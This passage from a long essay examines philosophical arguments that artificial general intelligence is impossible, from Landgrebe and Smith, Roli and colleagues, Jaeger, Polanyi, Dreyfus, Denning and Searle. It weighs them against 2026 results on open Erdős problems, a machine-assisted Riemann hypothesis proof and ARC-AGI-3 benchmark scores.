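In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023), Smith's colleague at the University at Buffalo, finds two meanings of "cannot" in the book. The word may mean that nobody now knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, or that no such method can exist. The conclusion that AGI is impossible requires the second meaning, but the evidence supports only the first. The book gives the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility but offers no comparable proof about complex systems.

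Landgrebe and Smith expect mathematicians to discover new types of model, but they think modelling complex systems would take an advance greater than the invention of calculus. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled this out. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, and that the opinion of great physicists is not a proof. He also notes that a textbook Landgrebe and Smith rely on, by Stefan Thurner, Rudolf Hanel and Peter Klimek (2018), contradicts them by describing complex systems as algorithmic.

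The book also compares AGI to a perpetual-motion machine. The comparison fails because well-established physical laws forbid perpetual motion, while no known law forbids AGI.

Rapaport's other main objection is that an AGI would not need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith write that inexact predictions are not good enough for a machine that replaces people in complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers are not that reliable. A self-driving car would be an improvement if it caused fewer serious accidents in total, even if it caused some that no human would. Landgrebe and Smith also count a machine as failing when it misses a pun or responds to a cry for help with a routine question, but people sometimes do both.

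This objection shows that "adequate" can mean two things in the five steps. If an adequate model is a complete one, step 4 is plausible, but step 2 is false, because no person has a complete model of the world or needs one to be intelligent. If an adequate model is one good enough to match a person, step 2 is reasonable, but neither the book nor the 2026 paper proves step 4.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that partial models will fail because their results deviate exponentially from reality. If a model's error doubles every second, it is 1,024 times as large after ten seconds. But if a machine looks again and corrects its estimate every tenth of a second, the error grows by only about 7 per cent between looks. Drivers also keep looking and correcting. Exponential error growth rules out long forecasts without new information, but intelligent action seldom requires them.

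Their book also claimed that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation taken as a whole. Rapaport observed in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably responded this way, though he thought it did not understand anything it produced. At a minimum, the claim about data was far too confident.

None of this shows that anyone can build an AGI, and Rapaport doubts that statistical learning alone will be enough. He compares the book's argument to the claim that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. A rocket could get there, but someone had to invent it. Landgrebe and Smith may be right that nobody will find the equivalent for AGI. Their premises justify doubt that anyone will, but not certainty.

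### Uses that nobody can list

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) make a related argument about improvisation, that algorithms cannot discover new affordances. The psychologist James Gibson used "affordance" to mean an opportunity or obstacle that the surroundings present to a living thing, such as a step it can climb or a locked door that keeps it out.

Their main example is an engine block. It is meant to drive a car, but it could also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, or deduce one use from another. For example, the fact that it is heavy enough to be a good paperweight does not show that its corners could crack a coconut.

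The argument runs as follows:

1. General intelligence requires finding new uses for things, as people do when they stop a leak with a cork, a waxed rag and duct tape.
2. Nobody can list all the possible uses of things in advance.
3. An algorithm can work only with the objects, properties and relations that its designers defined, or with what follows from them.
4. So an algorithm cannot find a truly new use.
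5. Organisms can, so no algorithm has general intelligence.

Roli and colleagues think giving the algorithm a body would not help. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts with only an engine block. Random movements might reveal that the block is hard, is sharp, and can be pushed to the left, but the robot could not determine that only the hardness and sharpness matter. If the solution takes several steps and no single step brings visible progress, the robot can succeed only by luck.

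But a robot can find a use for an object without a list of uses. Suppose the robot has 20 joints with 100 positions each, and sets them ten times a second. In ten seconds it can make 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ different sequences of movements. Nobody has listed these sequences, but they include every way the robot could crack a coconut in that time. The problem is to find one of them with a reasonable amount of search.

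Blind search would be hopeless, but the robot could use what it had learned from other objects. Roli and colleagues grant that a planning program could work out how to crack a coconut with an engine block if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. A machine could learn these general facts about materials without anyone having thought of using an engine block this way.

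Many roboticists take this approach. The survey *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) argues that a robot must learn affordances for itself by building an internal model that predicts how its actions will change the world. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* outlines a design for a robot that would work out new uses for objects from its memories of earlier actions and sensations. These proposals are evidence that affordances need not be fixed in advance, but because they are only proposals, they don't show that robots already improvise as well as people.

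Roli and colleagues reply to a similar objection, that neural networks find patterns nobody specified. They say the designers still choose the variables and the measure of success, so the goal comes from outside the network. This may show that a machine does not choose its own goals, but it does not show that the machine cannot find new ways to reach them.

Roli and colleagues also write that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, with nothing coming from the history of its internal organisation. A participant in the forum thread *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objected that an LLM's weights, the product of its training, are such a history. The objection is correct if history means memory. Roli and colleagues mean something narrower, since an organism also physically maintains and rebuilds itself, but they do not show that finding new uses requires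 this.

Roli and colleagues intend their argument to cover every program that a Turing machine could run. They exempt only systems of a different kind, such as robots made from living cells, and conclude that some behaviours of organisms are not Turing-computable. To establish this, they would need to identify a physical process in organisms that no program can simulate, but they do not identify one.

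They compare their conclusion to Gödel's theorem. People can always extend a formal model of an organism to include a behaviour it missed, but the model will never be complete. They also remark that the truths number theory cannot prove are exceedingly rare in practice. If the comparison holds, a machine could match an organism in nearly everything it does, which is all that AGI requires.

Their best evidence comes from simulated evolution. In programs such as Avida, digital organisms compete and reproduce, and some evolve into parasites, but the simulations always seem to stall at a certain level of complexity. This fits the claim that algorithms cannot produce anything truly new, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the simulated worlds contain too little for evolution to work with.

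### Algorithmic mimicry

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) proposes renaming the field "algorithmic mimicry". Jaeger bases this on how living things are organised. A cell's DNA specifies the enzymes that read and copy DNA, and those enzymes fold into working shapes only in conditions that the cell maintains. A cell therefore makes the machinery that reads its own instructions, but software does not build the computer that runs it. Jaeger concludes that organisms have goals of their own, beginning with staying alive, whereas an algorithm's goals always come from people.

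He also distinguishes small worlds from large ones, following the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as chess, every problem has a definite starting point, goal and set of options. In a large world, information is scarce and ambiguous, and an organism has to work out what its problem is before it can solve it. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this in general. To search for the relevant features of a situation, a program needs a set of candidates, but choosing them means deciding what is relevant, which requires another search, and so on without end.

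The same regress would defeat a bacterium if it had to search this way. Jaeger explains that bacteria avoid it because evolution has given them mechanisms that distinguish food from poison. A machine could likewise start with built-in preferences or acquire them in training. Like organisms, it would sometimes overlook something important.

A problem can be ill-defined even when its input is formally defined. A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, which belongs to a small world in Jaeger's sense. But whether it shows a dog is an ill-defined question, because nobody has written down exactly which grids count as a dog. Neural networks still learned to answer it from examples.

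Jaeger concedes that programs can emulate self-producing processes, for example with systems whose operations rewrite their own rules, and that algorithms may outperform people at particular cognitive tasks. He is less consistent about AGI. He writes in one place that it is "not possible" in the current algorithmic framework, and in another that it is "extremely unlikely". He predicts that if anyone does create AGI, it will come from a biological laboratory.

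Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, go further and claim that no algorithm can completely capture how organisms judge what is relevant. They reason that an organism's goals, actions and opportunities continually shape and define one another. But circular definitions do not by themselves prevent computation. The equations x = y/2 + 1 and y = x/2 + 1 define each number by the other, yet a program that starts from x = 0 and alternates between them gets ever closer to x = y = 2. Jaeger and colleagues mean a richer kind of circularity, in which new possibilities keep appearing, but the rewriting systems that Jaeger mentions can also produce new operations.

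Jaeger and colleagues are right that simulating a process on a computer does not show that the process is itself a computation. A simulated storm, for example, produces no actual rain. But Rapaport points out that imitating something made of information can produce the real thing. A simulated calculation gives a real answer, and a program that reliably imitated a good doctor's diagnoses would produce good diagnoses.

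Bakshi (2026) notes in *What General Intelligence Requires* that human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study, so researchers have to separate what any general intelligence needs from what humans happen to have. All intelligent organisms make themselves, but they also all consist largely of carbon compounds and water. A feature they share is not necessarily one that intelligence requires.

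Jaeger thinks self-manufacture is necessary because nothing matters to a system that does not have to keep itself alive. In July 2026 he was still arguing that the ability to judge which problems are worth solving is a basic difference between organisms and AI, according to the notes for the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026). If he is right, a computer might never want anything. But it could still pursue goals that people set, as employees do for their employers, and in doing so could outperform people at most economically valuable work.

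## The argument from skill, the body and meaning

Most people can ride a bicycle, but very few can explain how they stay upright. Much of what people know shows only in what they do, while a computer can work only with symbols. Some critics of AI conclude that computers cannot reproduce the most important part of human intelligence. Their argument is older than the one from complex systems.

### Knowledge that people cannot state

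The central idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who writes in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that people know some things they cannot tell. He calls this knowledge tacit. His examples include swimming, diagnosing a disease and recognising a face. A description of a friend's face would fit millions of other people, yet people can pick out the friend at a glance.

Polanyi explains this by how attention works. A cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular movements without noticing them individually. Attending to the movements spoils the performance, just as a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball. In one experiment he describes, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shocks, but they named the wrong syllables when asked which ones came before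 a shock.

The psychologists knew which syllables they were. Cycling also follows a rule that cyclists do not know. In his book *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi worked out that a cyclist who starts to fall has to steer into a curve, and that for a given lean the curve must be gentler at higher speeds. Its radius is r = v²/(g tan θ), where v is the speed, θ is the angle of lean and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres a second and a lean of 5 degrees, r is about 29 metres. Memorising this formula would not keep a beginner upright, but a computer with the right sensors and a motor on the handlebars could use it. Polanyi's cases show that people can do things they cannot explain, but not that no explanation exists. Polanyi accepts that studies of movement can identify some of the parts of a skill.

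### Dreyfus against programs made of rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used Polanyi's idea against AI. As Brey (2001) recounts, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recruited Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to evaluate its AI research. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led that research, and their programs proved theorems and solved puzzles by searching through possible steps, using rules of thumb to shorten the search.

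In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) examines a chess player's account of choosing a move. The player first notices that an enemy rook has no defender, and then calculates what to do about it. Dreyfus argues that the player found the rook without checking the pieces one at a time, because cues from the whole board, at the edge of the player's attention, made that area look promising. Programs could do the calculating but not this first step.

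He gave three reasons why a program could not replace this kind of awareness with explicit information:

- Nobody can list all the facts that might matter. A bet on a horse usually depends on its age, jockey and past results, but occasionally on whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checked every such possibility would never finish.
- Which facts are relevant depends on goals, and people often discover what they wanted only when they find something that satisfies them. A program that had to choose its own goals would need another program to guide the choice, and so on.
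- The meaning of a word depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings depend on it. A program that has to settle each meaning before using it goes round in a circle.

These are good objections to programs that handle facts one by one, but they have less force against neural networks. An LLM, for example, turns each word into a list of numbers and adjusts the list many times based on the words before it, so it never has to fully settle one word's meaning before it starts on the next.

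Dreyfus's predictions about particular tasks have mostly failed. He thought there would always be chess games that people could win and machines could not. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), beat Dreyfus himself, and thirty years later Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He also considered translation between natural languages and the recognition of varied, distorted patterns impossible for digital computers. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, reviews the four areas in which Dreyfus found AI stagnating and judges that neural networks now outperform people in game playing, translation and pattern recognition, but not in problem solving.

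AI researchers received the report badly. Newell and Simon criticised it vigorously, and Seymour Papert of MIT, in a draft reply called *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused Dreyfus of reviving "the old game of generating curious arguments". But Dreyfus was right about the methods he was evaluating, and his conclusion was narrower than his reputation suggests. It was, in the terms used earlier, a claim about present methods. He expected progress on everyday intelligence to come from computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing example. He pointed out that alchemists never made gold from lead, but physicists later did by working on the nucleus. His main mistake was to think that a new method would need a new kind of computer, since neural networks run on digital ones.

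In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus gave the body a larger role. He argued that AI researchers wrongly assumed that all knowledge can take the form of explicit rules and that the world consists of separate facts. In his view, people find their way around because they have bodies and needs, which make some things matter and others not. Someone who walks across a room to get a drink does not first have to describe the room.

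### Denning's representation problem

Denning (2026), in *Turing's Mistake*, extends the argument to all computers. He rejects two claims he attributes to Turing. One is that intelligence can exist without a body and so can arise in software. The other is that the imitation game can confirm a machine is intelligent.

Turing was less committed to the first claim than this suggests. At the end of his 1950 paper, he recommended trying abstract activities such as chess, but also giving a machine the best sense organs money can buy and teaching it English as people teach a child. Denning's doubts about the imitation game are easier to defend, because people who agree on how a machine performed may still disagree about what that means. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) finds that some people think LLMs have passed the test and therefore show signs of thinking, others think they have passed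 without being intelligent, and others think they have not passed.

Rejecting both claims does not make AGI impossible, since engineers can give a computer a robot body. Denning's case for impossibility depends on what he calls the representation problem:

1. A computer can process data and instructions only in an encoded, physical form that it can recognise.
2. Tacit knowledge resists encoding. People cannot put it into words, and nobody knows what to measure in the body to reveal it.
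3. So computers cannot have tacit knowledge.
4. Human-level intelligence requires tacit knowledge.
5. So no computer will have human-level intelligence.

The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five domains of tacit knowledge that Denning thinks machine learning cannot capture: common sense, everyday interactions with other people and the surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture.

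These domains are difficult for different reasons. Most common sense is easy to state one piece at a time, but there is a great deal of it. Performance skills are the closest to Polanyi's examples. Denning gives the example of a virtuoso violinist who cannot tell a pupil how to play beautifully. Feelings are experiences, and a machine might describe or recognise them accurately without having any.

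On culture, Denning argues that the assumptions behind any conversation come from earlier conversations, which rest on still earlier ones, without end. But people do not trace this chain either, since a child or an immigrant picks up a culture by taking part in it for some years. The more serious difficulty is that much of this conversation is never written down. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, use a 2014 study of physicists who explained why they ignored a fringe paper about gravitational waves. They relied largely on tacit knowledge built up by talking to one another within closed groups of experts. A model trained only on published text misses those conversations. This limits what LLMs can learn from their usual data, but it would not stop a machine that heard the conversations from learning from them.

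### What Cyc showed

Cyc was the most determined attempt to write common sense down. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier built programs that made discoveries by following rules of thumb. According to an archival essay on neonvagabond.xyz, these programs started well but stalled once they had exhausted their rules. One of them, EURISKO, won tournaments with unexpected tactics but had the same weakness. Lenat concluded that a program needs a very large stock of common sense, and in 1984 he began to supply it as logical statements.

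By Denning's account, Cyc had 25 million entries after 40 years, roughly a hundred times the few hundred thousand facts that Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, had once hoped would be enough. Yet Cyc never gave expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, enough common sense to behave like experts. Denning takes this as proof that people cannot state much of what makes someone an expert.

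Cyc is strong evidence against trying to build AGI by having people write down what they know and a program reason from it. It is weaker evidence for Polanyi's explanation, because the project might also have failed if its logic handled exceptions badly or if searching through millions of statements took too long. It provides hardly any evidence about machines that learn, because its builders wrote most of the knowledge themselves. Davis and Marcus (2015) still described progress on common sense as extremely slow. Their test questions included whether Prince William is taller than his baby son and whether a polyester shirt would make a salad. LLMs now answer both easily, though nobody gave them a list of such facts.

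### From a ranking of machines to "not computable"

Denning and Lewis's 2019 article reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. They rank machines by what they can learn:

| Level | Name | How the machine gets its abilities | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automation | Designers fix its function, and it only adjusts to feedback | Thermostat |
| 1 | Rule-based systems | People write logical rules | Deep Blue |
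| 2 | Supervised learning | A trainer supplies inputs with the right outputs | Face recognition |
| 3 | Unsupervised learning | It improves without an outside trainer | AlphaZero |
| 4 | Multiagent interactions | Many agents, sometimes including people, work together | Teams of chess players and computers |
| 5 | Creative AI | It would be creative without a human team | None in 2019 |
| 6 | Aspirational AI | It would think, understand and be conscious | None in 2019 |

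The principle behind the ranking is that machines at a lower level cannot learn functions that machines at a higher level can. In American Scientist, Denning and Lewis call this scientifically quantifiable, but they do not name a function that separates any level from the next. The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is also unclear. As AlphaZero plays against itself, its training program repeatedly adjusts its neural network to match the moves that a search found best and the results of the games. This is supervised learning with right answers that the program produces itself.

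The top levels of the ranking are empty, and Denning and Lewis thought AI was improving only at levels 2 to 4. They conclude from this that human intelligence is not computable. The ranking cannot support that conclusion, because it sorts methods of learning and computability is a property of functions. Everything that existed on levels 0 to 4, apart from the people in the teams, could run on an ordinary computer, and nothing in the ranking shows that levels 5 and 6 would require functions that no Turing machine computes.

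They make a better argument in their discussion of the top level. They write that much of what people think they know is spread among the people around them, and they cite the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela for the view that thought arises when organisms coordinate their actions. They infer that neither autonomous software nor a machine built from biological parts would be enough, because general intelligence needs a community and a language. This may be true, but a human raised in isolation would also lack both. The argument is a reason to put machines among people, but it has no bearing on whether their part in the community is computable.

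### Learning what nobody can state

Step 2 of the representation problem can mean either that people cannot describe their tacit knowledge, which Polanyi showed, or that no physical arrangement a computer can use could hold that knowledge. Step 3 follows only from the second meaning, which is much stronger. Kurt Fenstermacher, who studied knowledge management, pointed out this gap in a 2005 abstract that appears in *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?* He argues that being unable to explain some knowledge does not imply that it cannot be formally represented.

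Face recognition shows that the stronger meaning is false for at least one of Polanyi's own examples. Engineers give a neural network photographs labelled with names. The network produces a name for each photograph, and the training program measures the error and changes each connection slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the network can name people in photographs it has never seen. Nobody described how to recognise a face, and the finished network is a list of numbers that any computer can store.

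People acquire tacit knowledge in a partly similar way. Polanyi writes that a teacher's instructions always leave a gap, which pupils close by discovering for themselves what the teacher could not tell them. Medical students learn to diagnose by practising on patients under guidance. If knowledge had to be put into words before anyone could pass it on, people could not acquire tacit knowledge either.

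The Dreyfus brothers saw early that neural networks avoid the original objection. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), they wrote that the older approach was failing because it assumed that every domain has a theory, and that neural networks do not need this assumption. They were still unsure whether a network would generalise as people do. They thought it might require a humanlike body, needs and emotions to share people's sense of which rule is reasonable when several fit the same examples.

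That was a plausible guess, but what people write and do also reflects their sense of what is reasonable, so a network trained on enough of it may pick up much of that sense without having a body. Or it may learn only shortcuts, like the network in Denning and Lewis's example that read a stop sign as a speed limit sign because of a few pieces of tape.

Denning answers the learning objection by saying that neural networks do develop tacit knowledge, but of an alien kind. He calls it machine tacit knowledge and writes that people cannot read it, just as machines cannot read ours. But if networks have tacit knowledge of any kind, then a computer can have knowledge that cannot be stated, and step 3 fails as it stands. The remaining claim is that machine tacit knowledge will never be close enough to the human kind. The representation problem gives no reason to believe this, because it concerns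 whether machines can have tacit knowledge at all.

Philosophers also disagree about whether what neural networks acquire counts as tacit knowledge. Martin Davies proposed in 1990 that a system tacitly knows a rule only if a single internal state causes all the behaviour the rule describes. A system that stored a separate answer for every case would not qualify. Davies denied that neural networks could meet this standard, but Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that some features of LLMs' architecture allow them to meet it. Davies's standard concerns how a system produces its behaviour, so a machine could fail to meet it and still do everything a skilled person does.

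### What robots have learned

Performance skills are the hardest of Denning's domains for machines to learn from records, because a body has to act in time and deal with the results. One common method is imitation, in which a person steers a robot through a task many times while a computer records the camera images and the commands to the joints. A neural network then learns to predict the commands from the images, so the person never has to explain the skill.

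Small errors can accumulate. Suppose a robot makes a mistake once in 10,000 steps and the task takes 1,000 steps. If it recovers at once, it spends an average of 0.1 steps in error. If each mistake leads to situations that the demonstrations never covered, and it cannot recover, the average is about 50 steps. In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell showed how to reduce the problem by letting the learner act and having the teacher supply the right action in the situations it reaches. This is close to the practice under a teacher's guidance that Polanyi described. Robots can also improve by trial and error, often in a simulation.

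By the time Denning's book came out, robots had learned several skills that nobody could have written out as rules. In 2023 a team led by Elia Kaufmann reported that Swift, a small drone that had learned mainly in simulation, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its table-tennis robot had won 13 of 29 matches, beating every beginner and losing to every advanced player. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though they sometimes failed.

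These results refute the claim that machines cannot acquire skills that nobody can describe, but they do not show that robots can do the range of things an ordinary person does by hand. Swift depended on conditions similar to those it had trained in, and unlike the human pilots it had not learned to recover from a crash. Physical Intelligence trained its household robots on data that included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores, while a child has been awake for about 9,000 hours by the age of two. LLMs could learn from existing text, but nobody had collected a comparable record of what hands feel and do. The shortage of data may last for years, and it is a stronger reason to doubt present methods than to conclude that machines can never match human hands.

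Denning also argues that even if a robot learned to imitate skilled violinists, it could not grasp how the musician feels when playing or how the audience feels when listening. This shifts the objection from what the robot can do to what it experiences, and the best-known argument about that difference does not depend on skill.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a locked room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese characters, and a rule book in English, which identifies characters only by their shapes, tells him which ones to send back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program would do only what he does, so he concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

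He later put the argument more formally:

1. Programs consist entirely of rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. Minds have thoughts with meanings.
3. Handling symbols by their form is not enough to produce meanings.
4. So running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

The room is meant to establish premise 3, and the replies to Searle are mostly attempts to show that it does not.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system, and the whole system, including the rule book and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that he was the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. But he would then in effect be running a second set of abilities alongside his own, and the answers in Chinese might describe memories and tastes that he lacks. His sincere report in English that he does not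 understand Chinese would not settle whether the second process did, just as a single neuron's lack of understanding does not settle whether the brain has any.

The scale of the work also makes it hard to trust intuitions about whether the room as a whole understands anything. An LLM with 100 billion weights uses each weight about once for every piece of a word it produces, in one multiplication and one addition. Someone doing one operation a second by hand would need more than 6,000 years to produce each piece. The unreliability of these intuitions weakens Searle's argument, but it doesn't show that the process understands.

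The robot reply is to put the program inside a robot with cameras and limbs, to connect its symbols to the things they stand for. Searle answered that the cameras would only send him more symbols. He could operate the robot from the room without knowing that some of the characters came from a camera and that others moved an arm. He added that anyone who gives this reply already concedes that handling symbols is not enough by itself. Dreyfus's emphasis on the body fits the robot reply better than it fits Searle's position. If bodily engagement with the world gives words their meaning, a robot with the right kind of engagement might understand them.

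Searle rejected the idea that the right program is sufficient for thought, whatever it runs on. He accepted that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine, and he allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think too.

The Chinese room argument counts only against definitions of AGI that require understanding, because Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Denning writes that LLMs only manipulate words and cannot understand them, and he also predicts that they will never produce thought indistinguishable from a human's. The Chinese room supports only the first claim. To support the second, Denning would need to show that some tasks are impossible without understanding, and Searle assumes that conversation in Chinese does not require it.

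## How the arguments fare against what AI systems now do

Most of the impossibility arguments end in a conclusion that no experiment could settle soon. But several critics have also said what machines will fail to do, and results from 2026 bear on those forecasts:

- Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail on token sequences absent from their training material.
- *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that no algorithm can give a field a capability it lacked. Denning and Lewis, similarly, knew of no machine in 2019 that was creative without a human team.
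- Roli, Jaeger and their colleagues argue that a program cannot work out for itself what matters in an unfamiliar situation.
- Van Rooij and colleagues expect AI systems to go on being wrong in exponentially many situations, however much they improve.

Benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) can check all the forecasts except the last, but only if the model could not have memorised the answers. They cannot check the last because a system could pass any finite test and still be wrong in exponentially many other situations.

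### Sixty-eight open problems

A model might reproduce a known proof from memory, but only if someone has already found one. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, therefore presents a benchmark of unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the many hundreds of problems Erdős posed, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026. He picked those that looked hardest and most interesting, and included only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

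The model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A separate program accepts the proof only if it establishes exactly the statement Epoch supplied, using only permitted axioms. The model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, only an offline library of mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

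Epoch tested five models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

One of the five solutions settles a question from 1931 that *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls probably the longest-standing open Erdős problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} is an example, and so is {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction,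 however small, some sets have a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

The official score of 3 per cent may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved another famous Erdős conjecture in 18 pages, and the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines. The score does include failures, however. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI results in mathematics that "successes are announced and failures are not", so nobody can work out a success rate.

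By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Every model Epoch had tested by then had a training cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, so none could have learned a solution in training.

Landgrebe and Smith's forecast had already failed for ordinary new sentences. It has now failed in a much harder case, because Astra produced correct proofs that were not in its training material. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the proofs recombine known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom agree that solutions to open problems often do, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from repackaged old ones. But both points also apply to human solutions, so a forecast that didn't count any recombination as new would do little to distinguish machines from people.

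Landgrebe and Smith can reply better by distinguishing, as they do, between complex systems and what they call logic systems, whose behaviour can be described by explicit equations. Mathematics has explicit rules, so success there does not show that a machine can cope with an open conversation or a changing environment. That success does count against the claim that algorithms cannot be creative. Nobody guided Astra during its attempts, but Bloom had chosen the problems, and a system that solves problems well may still be poor at finding good ones. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it harder to discover the right intermediate statements than to prove them.

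### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with Claude, Anthropic's model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Many other results had been proved only by assuming it or a broader version of it.

The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Lean checks that each step follows from the last, but people still have to confirm that the code states the right problem. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the day after the release, the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. They had run several independent proof checkers, two of which have been formally proved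 unable to accept an incorrect argument.

By Alpöge's account, the human played a larger part than in Epoch's tests. He steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution.

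This affects the argument from Gödel's theorem. Koellner's example of a system whose consistency nobody could vouch for was Peano Arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. A proof that a machine helped to find, and that other machines checked, now gives people excellent reason to think this system is consistent. Lucas's argument survives, because he claimed only that each machine misses some truth that a person can see. But it is now harder to treat mathematicians' achievements as a sign of non-computational insight, as Penrose does.

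### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of abstract reasoning, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, all of which humans can solve. Players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. The score depends on both whether they finish and how many actions they need. To set the standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

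The results depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores on games that are not public, for each level of reasoning effort:

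| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more in the adapter with its reasoning setting off than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. It also corrects a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had published, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent in that harness, which is still an eightfold rise in about two months.

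OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol did far better when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, because the Standard harness is better for comparing models, while the adapter may be closer to the conditions of the human players, who could remember their earlier thinking.

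With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Other companies' models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists three models from November 2026 with scores of 97.7 per cent or more: OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The list does not separate results from the two harnesses, so its figures are not all comparable.

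Smaller teams have made progress too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports on a competition for open-source programs that can run offline. The best program scored 72.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. On the private puzzles of the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, four teams passed 85 per cent. The best score was 91.25 per cent, up from 24.03 per cent a year earlier.

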